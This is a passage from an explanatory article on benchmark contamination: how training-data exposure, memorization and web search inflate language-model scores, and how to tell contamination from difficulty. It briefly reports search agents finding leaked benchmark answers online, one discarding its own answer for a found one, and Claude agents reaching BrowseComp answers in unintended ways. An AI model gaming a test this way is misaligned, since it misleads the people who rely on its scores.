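If the model scores the same on exposed and unexposed items, contamination may have had no effect, or it may have raised accuracy on exposed items that were harder to begin with. If the two sets were about equally hard, the score on the unexposed items shows how much room there was for a gain, and a score of 95% leaves very little. Researchers usually need access to the training data to find out whether it included the answers, and how often and how late in training the model saw them. It also matters whether they tested the model before or after post-training, since Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated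 models showed their lead only afterward.

If a model scores lower on the exposed items, comparing their numbers, format and answers with the versions that were public before the training cutoff can help explain why. If the items have changed or the published answers were wrong, memorization may have led the model to wrong answers. Otherwise, the exposed items were probably just harder.

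## What do a source's age and popularity say about whether a model has seen it?

Most people who compare benchmark scores can't search the model's training data, so they guess whether the model has seen a source, usually from the source's age and popularity. These affect exposure in different ways.

An item can normally enter the training data only if it was public before the training cutoff. The longer it has been public, the more time people have had to copy it and the more chances web crawlers have had to save the copies. But a problem can remain in a printed booklet for forty years without anyone typing it out. Popularity affects how many people repost an item and whether they include written solutions.

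Li and colleagues compared Common Crawl pages from 2017 to 2020 with pages from the following three years. Although all the benchmarks had the same three extra years to leak, the share of contaminated items rose by only 0.3 percentage points for CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and 0.2 for WinoGrande, but by 8.3 for HellaSwag and as much as 21 for benchmarks built from exams.

### Format, language and developers' choices

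The exam benchmarks had the highest contamination rates in Li and colleagues' search, at 29.1% for MMLU and 45.8% for C-Eval. Researchers had often assumed that exam questions were fairly safe, because many were in Word and PDF files, some of them scanned, that crawlers tend to miss. But people had probably shared the questions widely elsewhere. Questions from an old, obscure competition may still exist only on paper, or as scans that no one has converted to text.

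A source's language also affects whether a model has seen it. C-Eval is in Chinese, and a developer that keeps mostly English pages would discard most copies of it. This may be why Mistral 7B did no better on the C-Eval questions with matching web pages than on those without, as the previous section described.

A source's popularity also matters less if developers choose it for a later training stage. Competition problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can check their answers, so a collection that appears on one web page could become a noticeable part of a small dataset. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* illustrates the possible effect with fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks scored 44.5% on one of them, Minerva Math. The same model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples scored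 37.5%.

### Four kinds of source

Age and popularity together give a rough guide to whether a model has seen a source. In this table, "old" means published years before the training cutoff and "new" means shortly before it.

| | Popular | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| **Old** | High: many copies, often with solutions | Uncertain: anything from no copies to a complete set with solutions |
| **New** | Moderate: copies spread quickly, but have had little time | Low: few copies, if any |

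A model's exposure to a new and popular source depends heavily on the gap between publication and the training cutoff, and a reader can often look up both dates. Exposure to an old and obscure source is much harder to check. For an old competition, it may depend on whether someone posted all the problems and solutions on a personal website in 2004, whether a crawler visited that site, and whether the developer's quality filters kept the page. Searching the web today doesn't settle this, since the page may have disappeared or gone up after the cutoff.

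The little-known competition in our invented example belongs in this cell. Its age shows only that the model could have trained on it. The next section covers what we can learn from the 45% score.

### Searching the web text that models train on

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine that finds exact strings in 46 terabytes of web text. They used it to search for up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and counted the item as contaminated if at least 80% of the stretches appeared in the corpus. For reading-comprehension benchmarks, they searched for the passage instead of the question.

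These are some of the contamination rates they found:

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | Another early 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
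| HumanEval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The Pile is a 1.3-terabyte collection of text. DCLM-baseline contains 17 terabytes of filtered pages from about a decade of Common Crawl. The last two columns are each for a single Common Crawl release of 8 to 9 terabytes.

Most benchmarks had lower rates in the January 2025 crawl than in DCLM-baseline, even though the crawl is newer. A single crawl contains only the pages visited at the time, while DCLM-baseline contains pages collected over many years. Rates can also vary a lot between crawls. SQuAD's was 2.7% in one early 2025 crawl and 33.0% in the other. A model's exposure to an old source therefore depends partly on which crawls its developer used.

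The search found much less contamination in the mathematics and coding benchmarks than in MMLU and ARC, but it probably missed some copies. It required an exact match, including capitalization, and two websites may write the same formula differently. It also couldn't detect reworded equivalents. It found that only 0.4% of MBPP items were contaminated in DCLM-baseline, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent of every MBPP item in Olmo 3's data.

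The matching rule can greatly change the measured contamination rate. Xu and colleagues found no contaminated HellaSwag items in any of the four corpora. Li and colleagues, who allowed small differences in wording, put the rate at 12.4%. Meta flagged 85% of HellaSwag when it searched Llama 3's pretraining data for matching eight-token sequences. These studies also searched different text, so comparing rates across studies is a poor way to judge which benchmark leaked more.

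When Xu and colleagues found a match for a test item, the answer was usually there too. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of contaminated items appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the figures were 58% and 30.2%.

Li and colleagues tried to connect contamination to the popularity of a benchmark's source material. They found 1.6% of CommonsenseQA items and 12.4% of HellaSwag items in Common Crawl. CommonsenseQA draws on ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts, and HellaSwag draws on the much more popular how-to website WikiHow. Popularity may well explain some of this gap, but the comparison has only two benchmarks, and they use their sources differently. People wrote new questions for CommonsenseQA, while HellaSwag contains passages taken from WikiHow, so an ordinary copy of a WikiHow article in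 Common Crawl can produce a match.

### How the number of copies affects recall

A model that trained on an item may still be unable to recall it. Much of the early evidence comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether models given the start of a training passage would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. The passages had appeared between 2 and 900 times in the training data. Models rarely reproduced passages they had seen only a few times. The share they reproduced rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 raises the share about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

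Longer prompts also drew out more of the passages. A model with 6 billion parameters reproduced 33% of them when given the preceding 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. Most test questions are short, so a model may fail to recall a solution that it would have reproduced from a longer extract.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied facts instead of exact text. For a question like "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

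Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To test this, the researchers removed from a training corpus the documents relevant to a sample of questions, then trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents were responsible for the higher accuracy.

They also found that facts common in one training corpus tended to be common in others. The rank correlations between the document counts in five corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. An outsider can therefore search a public corpus to get a reasonable idea of what is common in a private one. The search is less informative about rare items, which may be on a page that one corpus includes and another doesn't.

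Models seem to memorise popular texts better mainly because the training data contains more copies of them. Wei and colleagues added passages from popular and unpopular books to the Hubble models' training data, with the same range of copy counts for both. The model with 1 billion parameters memorised both kinds about equally well, and the model with 8 billion memorised the popular books only slightly better. So if an obscure competition appeared in the data as often as a famous one, a model would probably remember it about as well.

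The number of copies needed varies a lot with the task and the amount of other training text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, four copies of benchmark questions raised accuracy by only about 1 point, while 144 copies raised it by 19. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on about seven times the text usually recommended for its size, so it had plenty of opportunity to forget the questions. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested whether models would output email addresses from their training data. They output 3 of the 1,806 addresses that had appeared once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that had appeared at least 50 times. The rate barely changed up to 13 appearances and then rose steeply. The MATH experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues showed a similar jump.

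Popularity also predicts how well models remember the details of academic papers. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy score was 72% higher for the more heavily cited half of 100 papers. Citation counts are only a stand-in for how many copies of each paper were in the training data, which the study didn't measure.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined popularity and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against online databases. They then fitted this equation to 16 of the models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

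quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic popularity together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

In this equation, a tenfold increase in S always adds β inside the brackets, but its effect on quality depends on the starting point. A small increase in popularity changes quality about five times as much near 0.5 as near 0.95. Popularity should therefore matter most for models that recall some of the material but not nearly all of it. Topics with more published works also give a model more real papers to name, so the equation doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

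The largest models seem to retain far more rare facts than the 2022 results suggest. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without extra reasoning, however, they could not reliably answer differently worded questions about 25% to 33% of the facts. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be stored, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

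The same could be true of rare test items. A model might have stored a solution that it can't recall from the question alone, and reasoning or later training might help the model recall it. Kocyigit and Yildirim saw something like this when their contaminated models pulled ahead only after post-training. However, even a little-read Wikipedia article probably has more copies online than the solutions to an obscure competition.

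### Finding the answers during the test

Models that can search the web while they answer may find a benchmark's answers online even if their training data didn't include them. This can raise scores in the same way as contamination, though it falls outside our definition. Using test items written after the training cutoff doesn't prevent it, since the model can find pages published yesterday. The number of copies also matters less, because the model can read a single page during the test without having to remember it.

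In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search-based systems from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They checked whether the systems visited copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. The systems found copies for about 3% of Humanity's Last Exam questions, about 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, a system discarded its own answer and used the one it had found.

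The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Both runs used the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the drop. On GPQA, comparing affected questions with unaffected ones had shown no benefit from finding the dataset, but blocking the site showed that the system that searched most extensively had benefited.

So few questions were affected that a drop of this size would change the overall score by less than a point. But Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaked answers. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Some of the later pages may have contained legitimate information, and the date filter was imperfect, so these drops don't measure the leak precisely.

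Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers on any website. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and had a language model check whether the pages it read gave the answer:

| Benchmark | Year | Questions with the answer found |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2021 | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 42 of 544 (7.7%) |
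| MedMCQA | 2022 | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 2025 | 3 of 149 (2.0%) |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 9 of 298 (3.0%) |

The older benchmarks leaked more overall, which Wang and colleagues attribute to years of reposting on exam-preparation sites and forums. But age doesn't explain everything, since MedQA leaked about as much as Medbullets. The system also searched longer on MedMCQA, averaging about 16 steps per question against 6.5 on MedQA, so it had more chances to come across an answer.

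Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This matches the gap between the system's score on the whole subset (24.8%) and its score on the questions where its searches returned no benchmark-related sites (20.8%). But the questions without such sites may have been harder, and the system found the answers to only three questions in the subset, which could account for at most 2 points.

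Finding the answers online also adds little to a model's score when it can already answer the questions without searching. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

Developers can block known leaks, but they may not catch all of them. After improving its detection, Anthropic found 11 more cases in which a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. It blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems. The agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

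## What does a lower score on an older, unpopular source imply?

In the invented example, a model scores 85% on a famous competition and 45% on an older, little-known one. Observed accuracy equals clean accuracy plus the contamination gain, so the 40-point gap has two parts:

gap = (difference in clean accuracy) + (difference in contamination gain)

Many combinations add up to 40 points. Each row of this table gives scores of 85% and 45%, assuming that the model gets every recalled item right (h = 1):

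| What the model recalls | Clean accuracy, famous | Recalled share, famous | Clean accuracy, obscure | Recalled share, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous items only | 45% | 73% | 45% | 0% |
| Items from both | 70% | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| Nothing | 85% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Obscure items only | 85% | 0% | 25% | 27% |

The two scores alone don't justify concluding that the obscure source is clean, that the score on the famous source is inflated, or that contamination cannot matter. Each conclusion rules out some of these rows.

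### Is the obscure source clean?

If the model remembered the answers to most of the old problems, it would have scored higher than 45%. The formula for observed accuracy turns this into a limit on the recalled share:

A = (1 − c)a + c·h

The term (1 − c)a can't be negative, so A is at least c·h, and therefore

c ≤ A/h

If a model correctly answers every item it recalls, a score of 45% means that it recalls at most 45% of the items, and a score of 10% means that it recalls at most 10%. It reaches these limits only when every correct answer comes from memory, which means its clean accuracy is zero.

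A reader who knows that the clean accuracy is at least some value, a_min, can set a tighter limit:

c ≤ (A − a_min)/(h − a_min)

If clean accuracy is at least 30% and recall is perfect, the limit falls from 45% to 0.15/0.70, or about 21%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone gives a minimum clean accuracy of about 25%. For open-ended problems, the minimum could come from the model's score on new problems that are at least as hard.

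The limit is looser when memory is less reliable:

| Recall accuracy (h) | Score of 45% | Score of 45%, clean accuracy at least 30% | Score of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 21% | 10% |
| 80% | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 60% | 75% | 50% | 17% |

A model could have memorized parts of the solutions to three-quarters of the old problems and still score 45%. A low score shows only that the model isn't answering most of the items correctly from memory. The training data could still contain every problem in the source, since models often fail to retain what they were trained on.

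The limit on how many test problems a model could have seen in training also depends on the model. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems*, gave three models 30 problems from the Missouri Collegiate Mathematics Competition, which they considered too little known to be a serious contamination risk. GPT-4o-mini got 23% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 60% and DeepSeek-V3 83%. If a model correctly answers every problem it saw in training, GPT-4o-mini could have seen at most 23% of these problems. DeepSeek-V3 could have seen up to 83%, so its score rules out little.

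The argument that this source is clean therefore depends on its obscurity, but its problems may be better known than the competition itself. The organisers take some of them from more famous contests, including the Putnam (a competition for North American undergraduates) and the olympiads of the USSR, so a model could have seen them as problems from those contests. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub write that using underrepresented datasets prevents contamination, but their study didn't test this.

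Material in a small language can be at higher risk of having been in the training data. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of speech recognition in West Frisian, points out that such languages have little text and that people keep reusing the same few sources. A developer that wants any Frisian data will probably collect those sources, including any that a benchmark uses. The researchers therefore recorded new speech from unpublished text.

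*LingGym* (2025), a difficult benchmark built from specialist linguistics material, offers weaker evidence of the same problem. When models were given only the raw sentences, without the linguistic information needed to work out the answers, they all still beat the 25% expected from guessing, and larger models did better. The researchers took this as a sign of contamination. But a model could also beat chance because it had read other text in those languages, which would not count as contamination under our definition.

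Searching for the source is more informative than relying on its reputation. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports an online search that found the 2026 Turkish mathematics olympiad only in the organiser's PDF, whereas AIME problems appear in public datasets within days. The olympiad also took place after every model in the study was released, so none of them could have trained on it, which can't be guaranteed for an old competition.

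### Is the famous source inflated?

Taking 45% as the model's real accuracy on the famous competition assumes that its clean accuracy is the same on both sources. In that case, the model must recall a large share of the famous problems:

c = (A − a)/(h − a) = (0.85 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 73%

This is possible. For example, Qwen2.5-Math could complete more than half the problems in MATH-500 word for word. But the required share falls quickly if the famous problems are easier for the model. If its clean accuracy on them is 75%, the required share is 40%.

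Equal clean accuracy is a strong assumption, because a model's scores can differ greatly even between two little-known sources. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) contains 30,676 olympiad problems from the official booklets of 47 countries, and GPT-5 solved 69.3% of the 6,400 used for testing. GPT-5 scored 35.89%, about 33 points lower, on *EEFSUVA* (2025), a much smaller benchmark that draws on little-circulated olympiads from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

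Grading may explain some of that difference. Wen and colleagues had GPT-5 mark each written solution from 0 to 7 and counted a 6 or 7 as correct, while EEFSUVA requires a single numerical answer. Some of the national problems also circulate online, so contamination may have raised the higher score. Still, a large gap can arise even when neither set of problems comes from a famous competition.

The weaker claim that contamination raised the 85% score by some amount is easier to defend. It requires only that the model recalls some of the famous problems and would otherwise have got some of those wrong. It doesn't justify replacing 85% with 45%.

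### Does the older source's lower score rule out contamination?

Some people argue that the older competition's lower score shows that contamination had no effect. They reason that its problems have had longer to leak into training data, so contamination should have raised that score more.

This argument treats age as a measure of exposure, but exposure also depends on popularity. A few copies of an old source might not visibly change a model's score on it, just as a few copies of the MATH test set didn't in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. But scores on a newer, popular source could rise a lot.

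The argument would fail even if the older source had leaked more. In the "Obscure items only" row of the table, memory adds 20 points to the obscure score and nothing to the famous one. The obscure score is still 40 points lower because the obscure problems are much harder for the model.

*EEFSUVA* makes a similar argument, which is partly right. All its problems come from the open web, and most are at least five years old, so models may have trained on them. The paper argues that contamination should raise scores, not lower them. Unless memorised material misled the models, this is a good defence of the claim that they find these problems hard, since contamination could only have hidden some of the difficulty. But contamination may still have affected the comparison with famous competitions, because it might have raised scores on those more.

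### Other explanations for a low score

The old problems may be harder, either because the competition was aimed at stronger students or because it favoured topics on which models do worse. GPT-5 solved 80.3% of the algebra problems that Wen and colleagues collected, 65.3% of those in discrete mathematics (which includes counting problems) and 61.1% of those in geometry. A model could therefore score almost 20 points lower on a source that is mostly geometry than on one that is mostly algebra. More than half of the olympiad problems in EEFSUVA are about combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

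The style may also be unfamiliar. A model that has practised on thousands of problems in the style of a famous competition may become better at new problems in that style. This gain also comes from training data, but it isn't contamination, because it raises the model's clean accuracy on the famous source. Notation can differ too. For example, Russian textbooks write tg x where English ones write tan x.

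Old problems often reach a benchmark through scanning and translation, which can introduce errors. If a scan loses the superscript in 2¹⁰, the problem says 210 and the model answers a different question. To catch such errors, Wen and colleagues compared the extracted text with the scanner's output, had GPT-4.1 compare it with images of the original pages, and manually reviewed doubtful cases. They kept a problem only if all the checks agreed.

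*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* measures the effect of language by translating the 30 problems of AIME 2026 into Portuguese and Turkish, with native speakers checking the translations. Since the problems are the same in every version, a lower score in Turkish can't come from harder mathematics. It could come from the language or from a poor translation, so the paper also uses 166 Portuguese exam questions and 32 Turkish olympiad problems in their original languages.

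The answer key may be wrong or outdated. For example, a problem that refers to "this year" has a different answer now than the one printed in 1994.

Errors like these would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. Suppose the model gets every faulty problem wrong and would get 85% of the old problems right if none were faulty. Its score would fall to 45% only if 47% of the problems were faulty. Someone who checked a few dozen problems against the original booklet would almost certainly notice that many errors.

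Chance matters most when a source has few problems. If each competition supplied 40 problems, the model got 34 right on one and 18 on the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 to 59 percentage points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap's size is very uncertain. On the 30 Missouri problems, the 95% intervals for accuracy were 69% to 97% for DeepSeek-V3, 42% to 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 8% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

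### How much evidence is the gap?

A gap between two sources is evidence of contamination only to the extent that it is more likely with contamination than without it. The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning. Before seeing the scores, a reader thinks it equally likely that contamination raised the famous score and that it didn't. The reader judges that a gap this large would appear 50% of the time with contamination and 20% of the time without it, because the old problems might be harder. Bayes' rule gives the probability of contamination after seeing the gap:

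(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.25/0.35 ≈ 71%

Now suppose someone selects problems of equal difficulty from the two competitions and the gap remains. Unequal difficulty would now rarely produce it, so the 20% falls to 2%:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.25/0.26 ≈ 96%

Matching the difficulty changes the result this much because it makes a large gap much less likely without contamination. If large gaps were equally common with and without contamination, seeing one would leave the reader's estimate at 50%.

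The starting probability matters too. A reader who began with a 20% probability of contamination would reach only 38% after seeing the unmatched gap and 86% after seeing the matched one. Neither calculation estimates how many points contamination added. The calculations also treat contamination and unequal difficulty as alternatives, although both can contribute to the same gap.

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation to detect contamination. They compare a model's accuracy on a benchmark with its accuracy on rewritten versions of the same problems, which have new wording and numbers but need the same steps. For example, a 12-inch stack of six books at 80 pages to the inch becomes a 15-inch stack of five notebooks at 90 pages to the inch. The model has to answer immediately, without written working.

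They then calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. They use a published formula to convert the p-value into the strongest evidence for contamination it could provide, and combine that with a starting probability of 50%. A p-value of 0.05 gives a 71% probability of contamination, the same as in the unmatched example above. Any p-value above about 0.37 leaves the probability at 50%.

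They first tried the method on models whose developers had confirmed training on the problems being tested. Qwen2.5-Math got 53.1% of 700 MATH problems right and 35.3% of the rewritten ones, which gives a probability close to 100%. On GSM1K, a set of problems published after the model's training cutoff, it got 23.5% right and 22.0% of the rewritten ones, which gives a probability of 50%.

The p-value accounts only for chance, so the method depends on the rewritten problems being as hard as the originals. The GSM1K result is evidence that they are, because rewriting unseen problems made little difference to the score. A second check, in which Qwen2.5-Math could write out its working on GSM8K problems, is less convincing. The model got 95.8% of the originals and 96.2% of the rewritten problems right, and with scores so close to 100%, a moderate difference in difficulty would hardly show.

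### OlymMATH, EEFSUVA and Greenblatt's 907 problems

OlymMATH (2025) is a set of 200 olympiad problems with numerical answers, available in English and Chinese. Its makers took the problems from printed books to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. This is a reason to think the source is clean that doesn't depend on a low score. But books get scanned, and their problems may come from competitions whose problems are also online. Wen and colleagues list OlymMATH's sources as official websites and the forum of Art of Problem Solving, a popular site for competition mathematics, rather than printed books. If they are right, the main reason for expecting low exposure disappears. And if a model scored lower on OlymMATH than on a famous competition, the problems' printed origin wouldn't show whether difficulty was the cause.

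EEFSUVA contains 39 olympiad problems and six from books by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold. One asks for the greatest integer n above 10 that leaves an odd remainder when divided by every square between 2 and n/2. (The answer is 505.) The paper compares the models' scores with their results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

| Model | EEFSUVA | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|
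| GPT-5 Thinking | 35.89% | 38.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 31.55% |

The paper describes a notable decline on the less familiar problems and suggests that contamination may have inflated models' scores on other benchmarks. GPT-5's score drops by about 2 points. That score matches 14 correct answers out of 39, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 51%, so there may be no real decline.

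Gemini's decline is too large to be chance, but contamination of the IMO problems can't explain it, because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the olympiad took place in July 2025. The two tests also award credit differently, since the IMO gives some marks for a partial proof and EEFSUVA gives none for a wrong number. Gemini scored zero on EEFSUVA despite earning almost a third of the IMO marks, so it is also worth checking whether the prompt or the answer format caused some of the failures.

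The design therefore gives some support to the conclusion that the obscure source is clean, but none to the conclusion that the famous source is inflated. Gemini scored zero, so it answered none of the problems correctly from memory, but GPT-5 could have recalled up to 14. The paper also proposes limited exposure, the models' reasoning habits and the difficulty of the problems as causes of the low scores, and the comparison can't separate them.

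The strongest case for inflation comes from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt wanted to measure how well models do mathematics without writing out any working, which required problems whose answers they had not memorised. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of the problems from MATH and from past AIME and AMC contests (top scorers on the AMC qualify for AIME), and its solve rate was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. A model working out its answers should solve fewer of the harder problems, so Greenblatt judged all three sources strongly contaminated.

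Greenblatt then put together 907 other problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, about 250 from relatively obscure Hungarian high-school contests, and about 40 from the latest HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Opus 4.5 got 45% of them right when the prompt included each problem once and 51% when the prompt repeated the problem.

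Unequal difficulty is unlikely to explain this gap, at least for AIME. Greenblatt deliberately chose fairly easy problems, and most AIME problems are harder, so a model with no memory of the AIME problems should have done worse on them. Opus 4.5 itself rated the difficulty of the problems, but the solve rate fell smoothly as rated difficulty rose within the new set. If the ratings had been meaningless, the solve rate would have been flat on the new set as well.

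The model must have recalled roughly 59% to 82% of the famous problems if its clean accuracy on them was also between 45% and 51%, and more if its clean accuracy was lower, as seems likely for AIME.

The design also provides some evidence that the model wasn't recalling the obscure problems. The HMMT problems appeared after the training cutoff, so they serve as a small reference benchmark. At a given level of difficulty, the model solved the Hungarian, MATHCOUNTS and HMMT problems at similar rates, whereas recall should have raised its solve rate on the older ones. But with only 40 problems, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. Greenblatt guesses that most of the problems are in the training data, though probably without the answers next to them.

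Faulty problems probably didn't lower the score much. Greenblatt used Opus 4.5 to extract the problems from PDFs without serious checks, and thinks that fewer than 98% of the answers are correct. But when Opus 4.5 wrote out its working, it matched the listed answer on 90.6% of the problems. Even if the remaining 9.4% were all faulty and the model got them all wrong when answering without written working, its accuracy on the sound problems would be about 50% instead of 45%.

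About two-thirds of the set comes from MATHCOUNTS, which is well known, so this is not a clean comparison of famous and obscure sources. The post also doesn't report how many famous problems the model attempted, or separate scores for MATH, AIME and AMC.

The results also apply only to answers without written working. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the 907 problems without working and 90.6% when it was allowed to reason. A score that high leaves much less room for memory to raise it. The experiments by Lan and colleagues show the same pattern on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math scored 12 points higher on the original problems than on the rewritten ones when it answered without working, but no higher when it wrote out its working.

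## How can a difference in difficulty be told apart from contamination?

In the invented example, the model scored 85% on the famous competition and 45% on the obscure one. The famous problems may be easier, the model may have memorized them, or both may be true. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to estimate what the model would have scored on the famous problems if it had never seen them. They can base the estimate on new problems of the same difficulty, other models' scores, rewritten versions of the problems, or how fast the score falls as problems get harder. They can also test directly whether the model has memorized the problems.

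### Writing new problems of the same difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1K, a benchmark built to match GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark OpenAI published in 2021.

The team at Scale AI, a data company, had people write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and a target number of solution steps, so that the new set would have the same mix of short and long problems. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a quality audit. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K,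 which left 1,205.

They checked the match in three ways:

- They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1K, and paid them for finding the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 problems for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1K.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have trained on GSM8K, and found little difference between the two sets.

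The first check is convincing because it includes 1,205 attempts. The other two are weaker. With only 14 people, the difference of 0.29 problems is smaller than its standard error (about 0.4), so GSM1K could be slightly easier or slightly harder for humans. Models as weak as GPT-2 solve so few of these problems that a difference in difficulty would hardly show.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the leading models of mid-2024. Some scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both sets. This variation is better evidence against a difficulty explanation than any of the three checks, because a harder test should have lowered nearly every model's score.

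The strongest models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the problems without relying on memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the training data for only its largest model.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, since models usually assign higher probability to text they trained on. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy, but the correlation was modest (a rank correlation of 0.36). Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the text fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it high probability and hardly dropped, even though their published training data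 contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination probably does not fully explain the drops. A developer can also raise a GSM8K score by training on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on GSM8K.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts the results as a reason for concern about exposure but says they don't rule out every other explanation. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2% to 7% from GSM8K to GSM1K for a family of models called SDAR-Chat. One of these models scored 86.1% on GSM8K, 82.6% on GSM1K and 75.9% on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems by, for example, adding irrelevant information. Only the drop on GSM1K is much evidence of memorization, since irrelevant information would make the problems harder even for a model that had never seen GSM8K. The paper also assumes that no model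 could have trained on GSM1K. That assumption becomes less safe over time, because Zhang and colleagues had committed to publishing GSM1K by June 2025 at the latest.

Braun rejects comparisons between items from different sources, so the obscure competition in the invented example can't serve as a twin of the famous one, and someone would have to commission a twin instead. Braun accepts a commissioned twin such as GSM1K as an approximate match, and also accepts randomly splitting one pool of items before training or using the held-out part of a training corpus. Only the random split gives an exact match, and only someone who controls the training can do it.

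### Using other models to correct for difficulty

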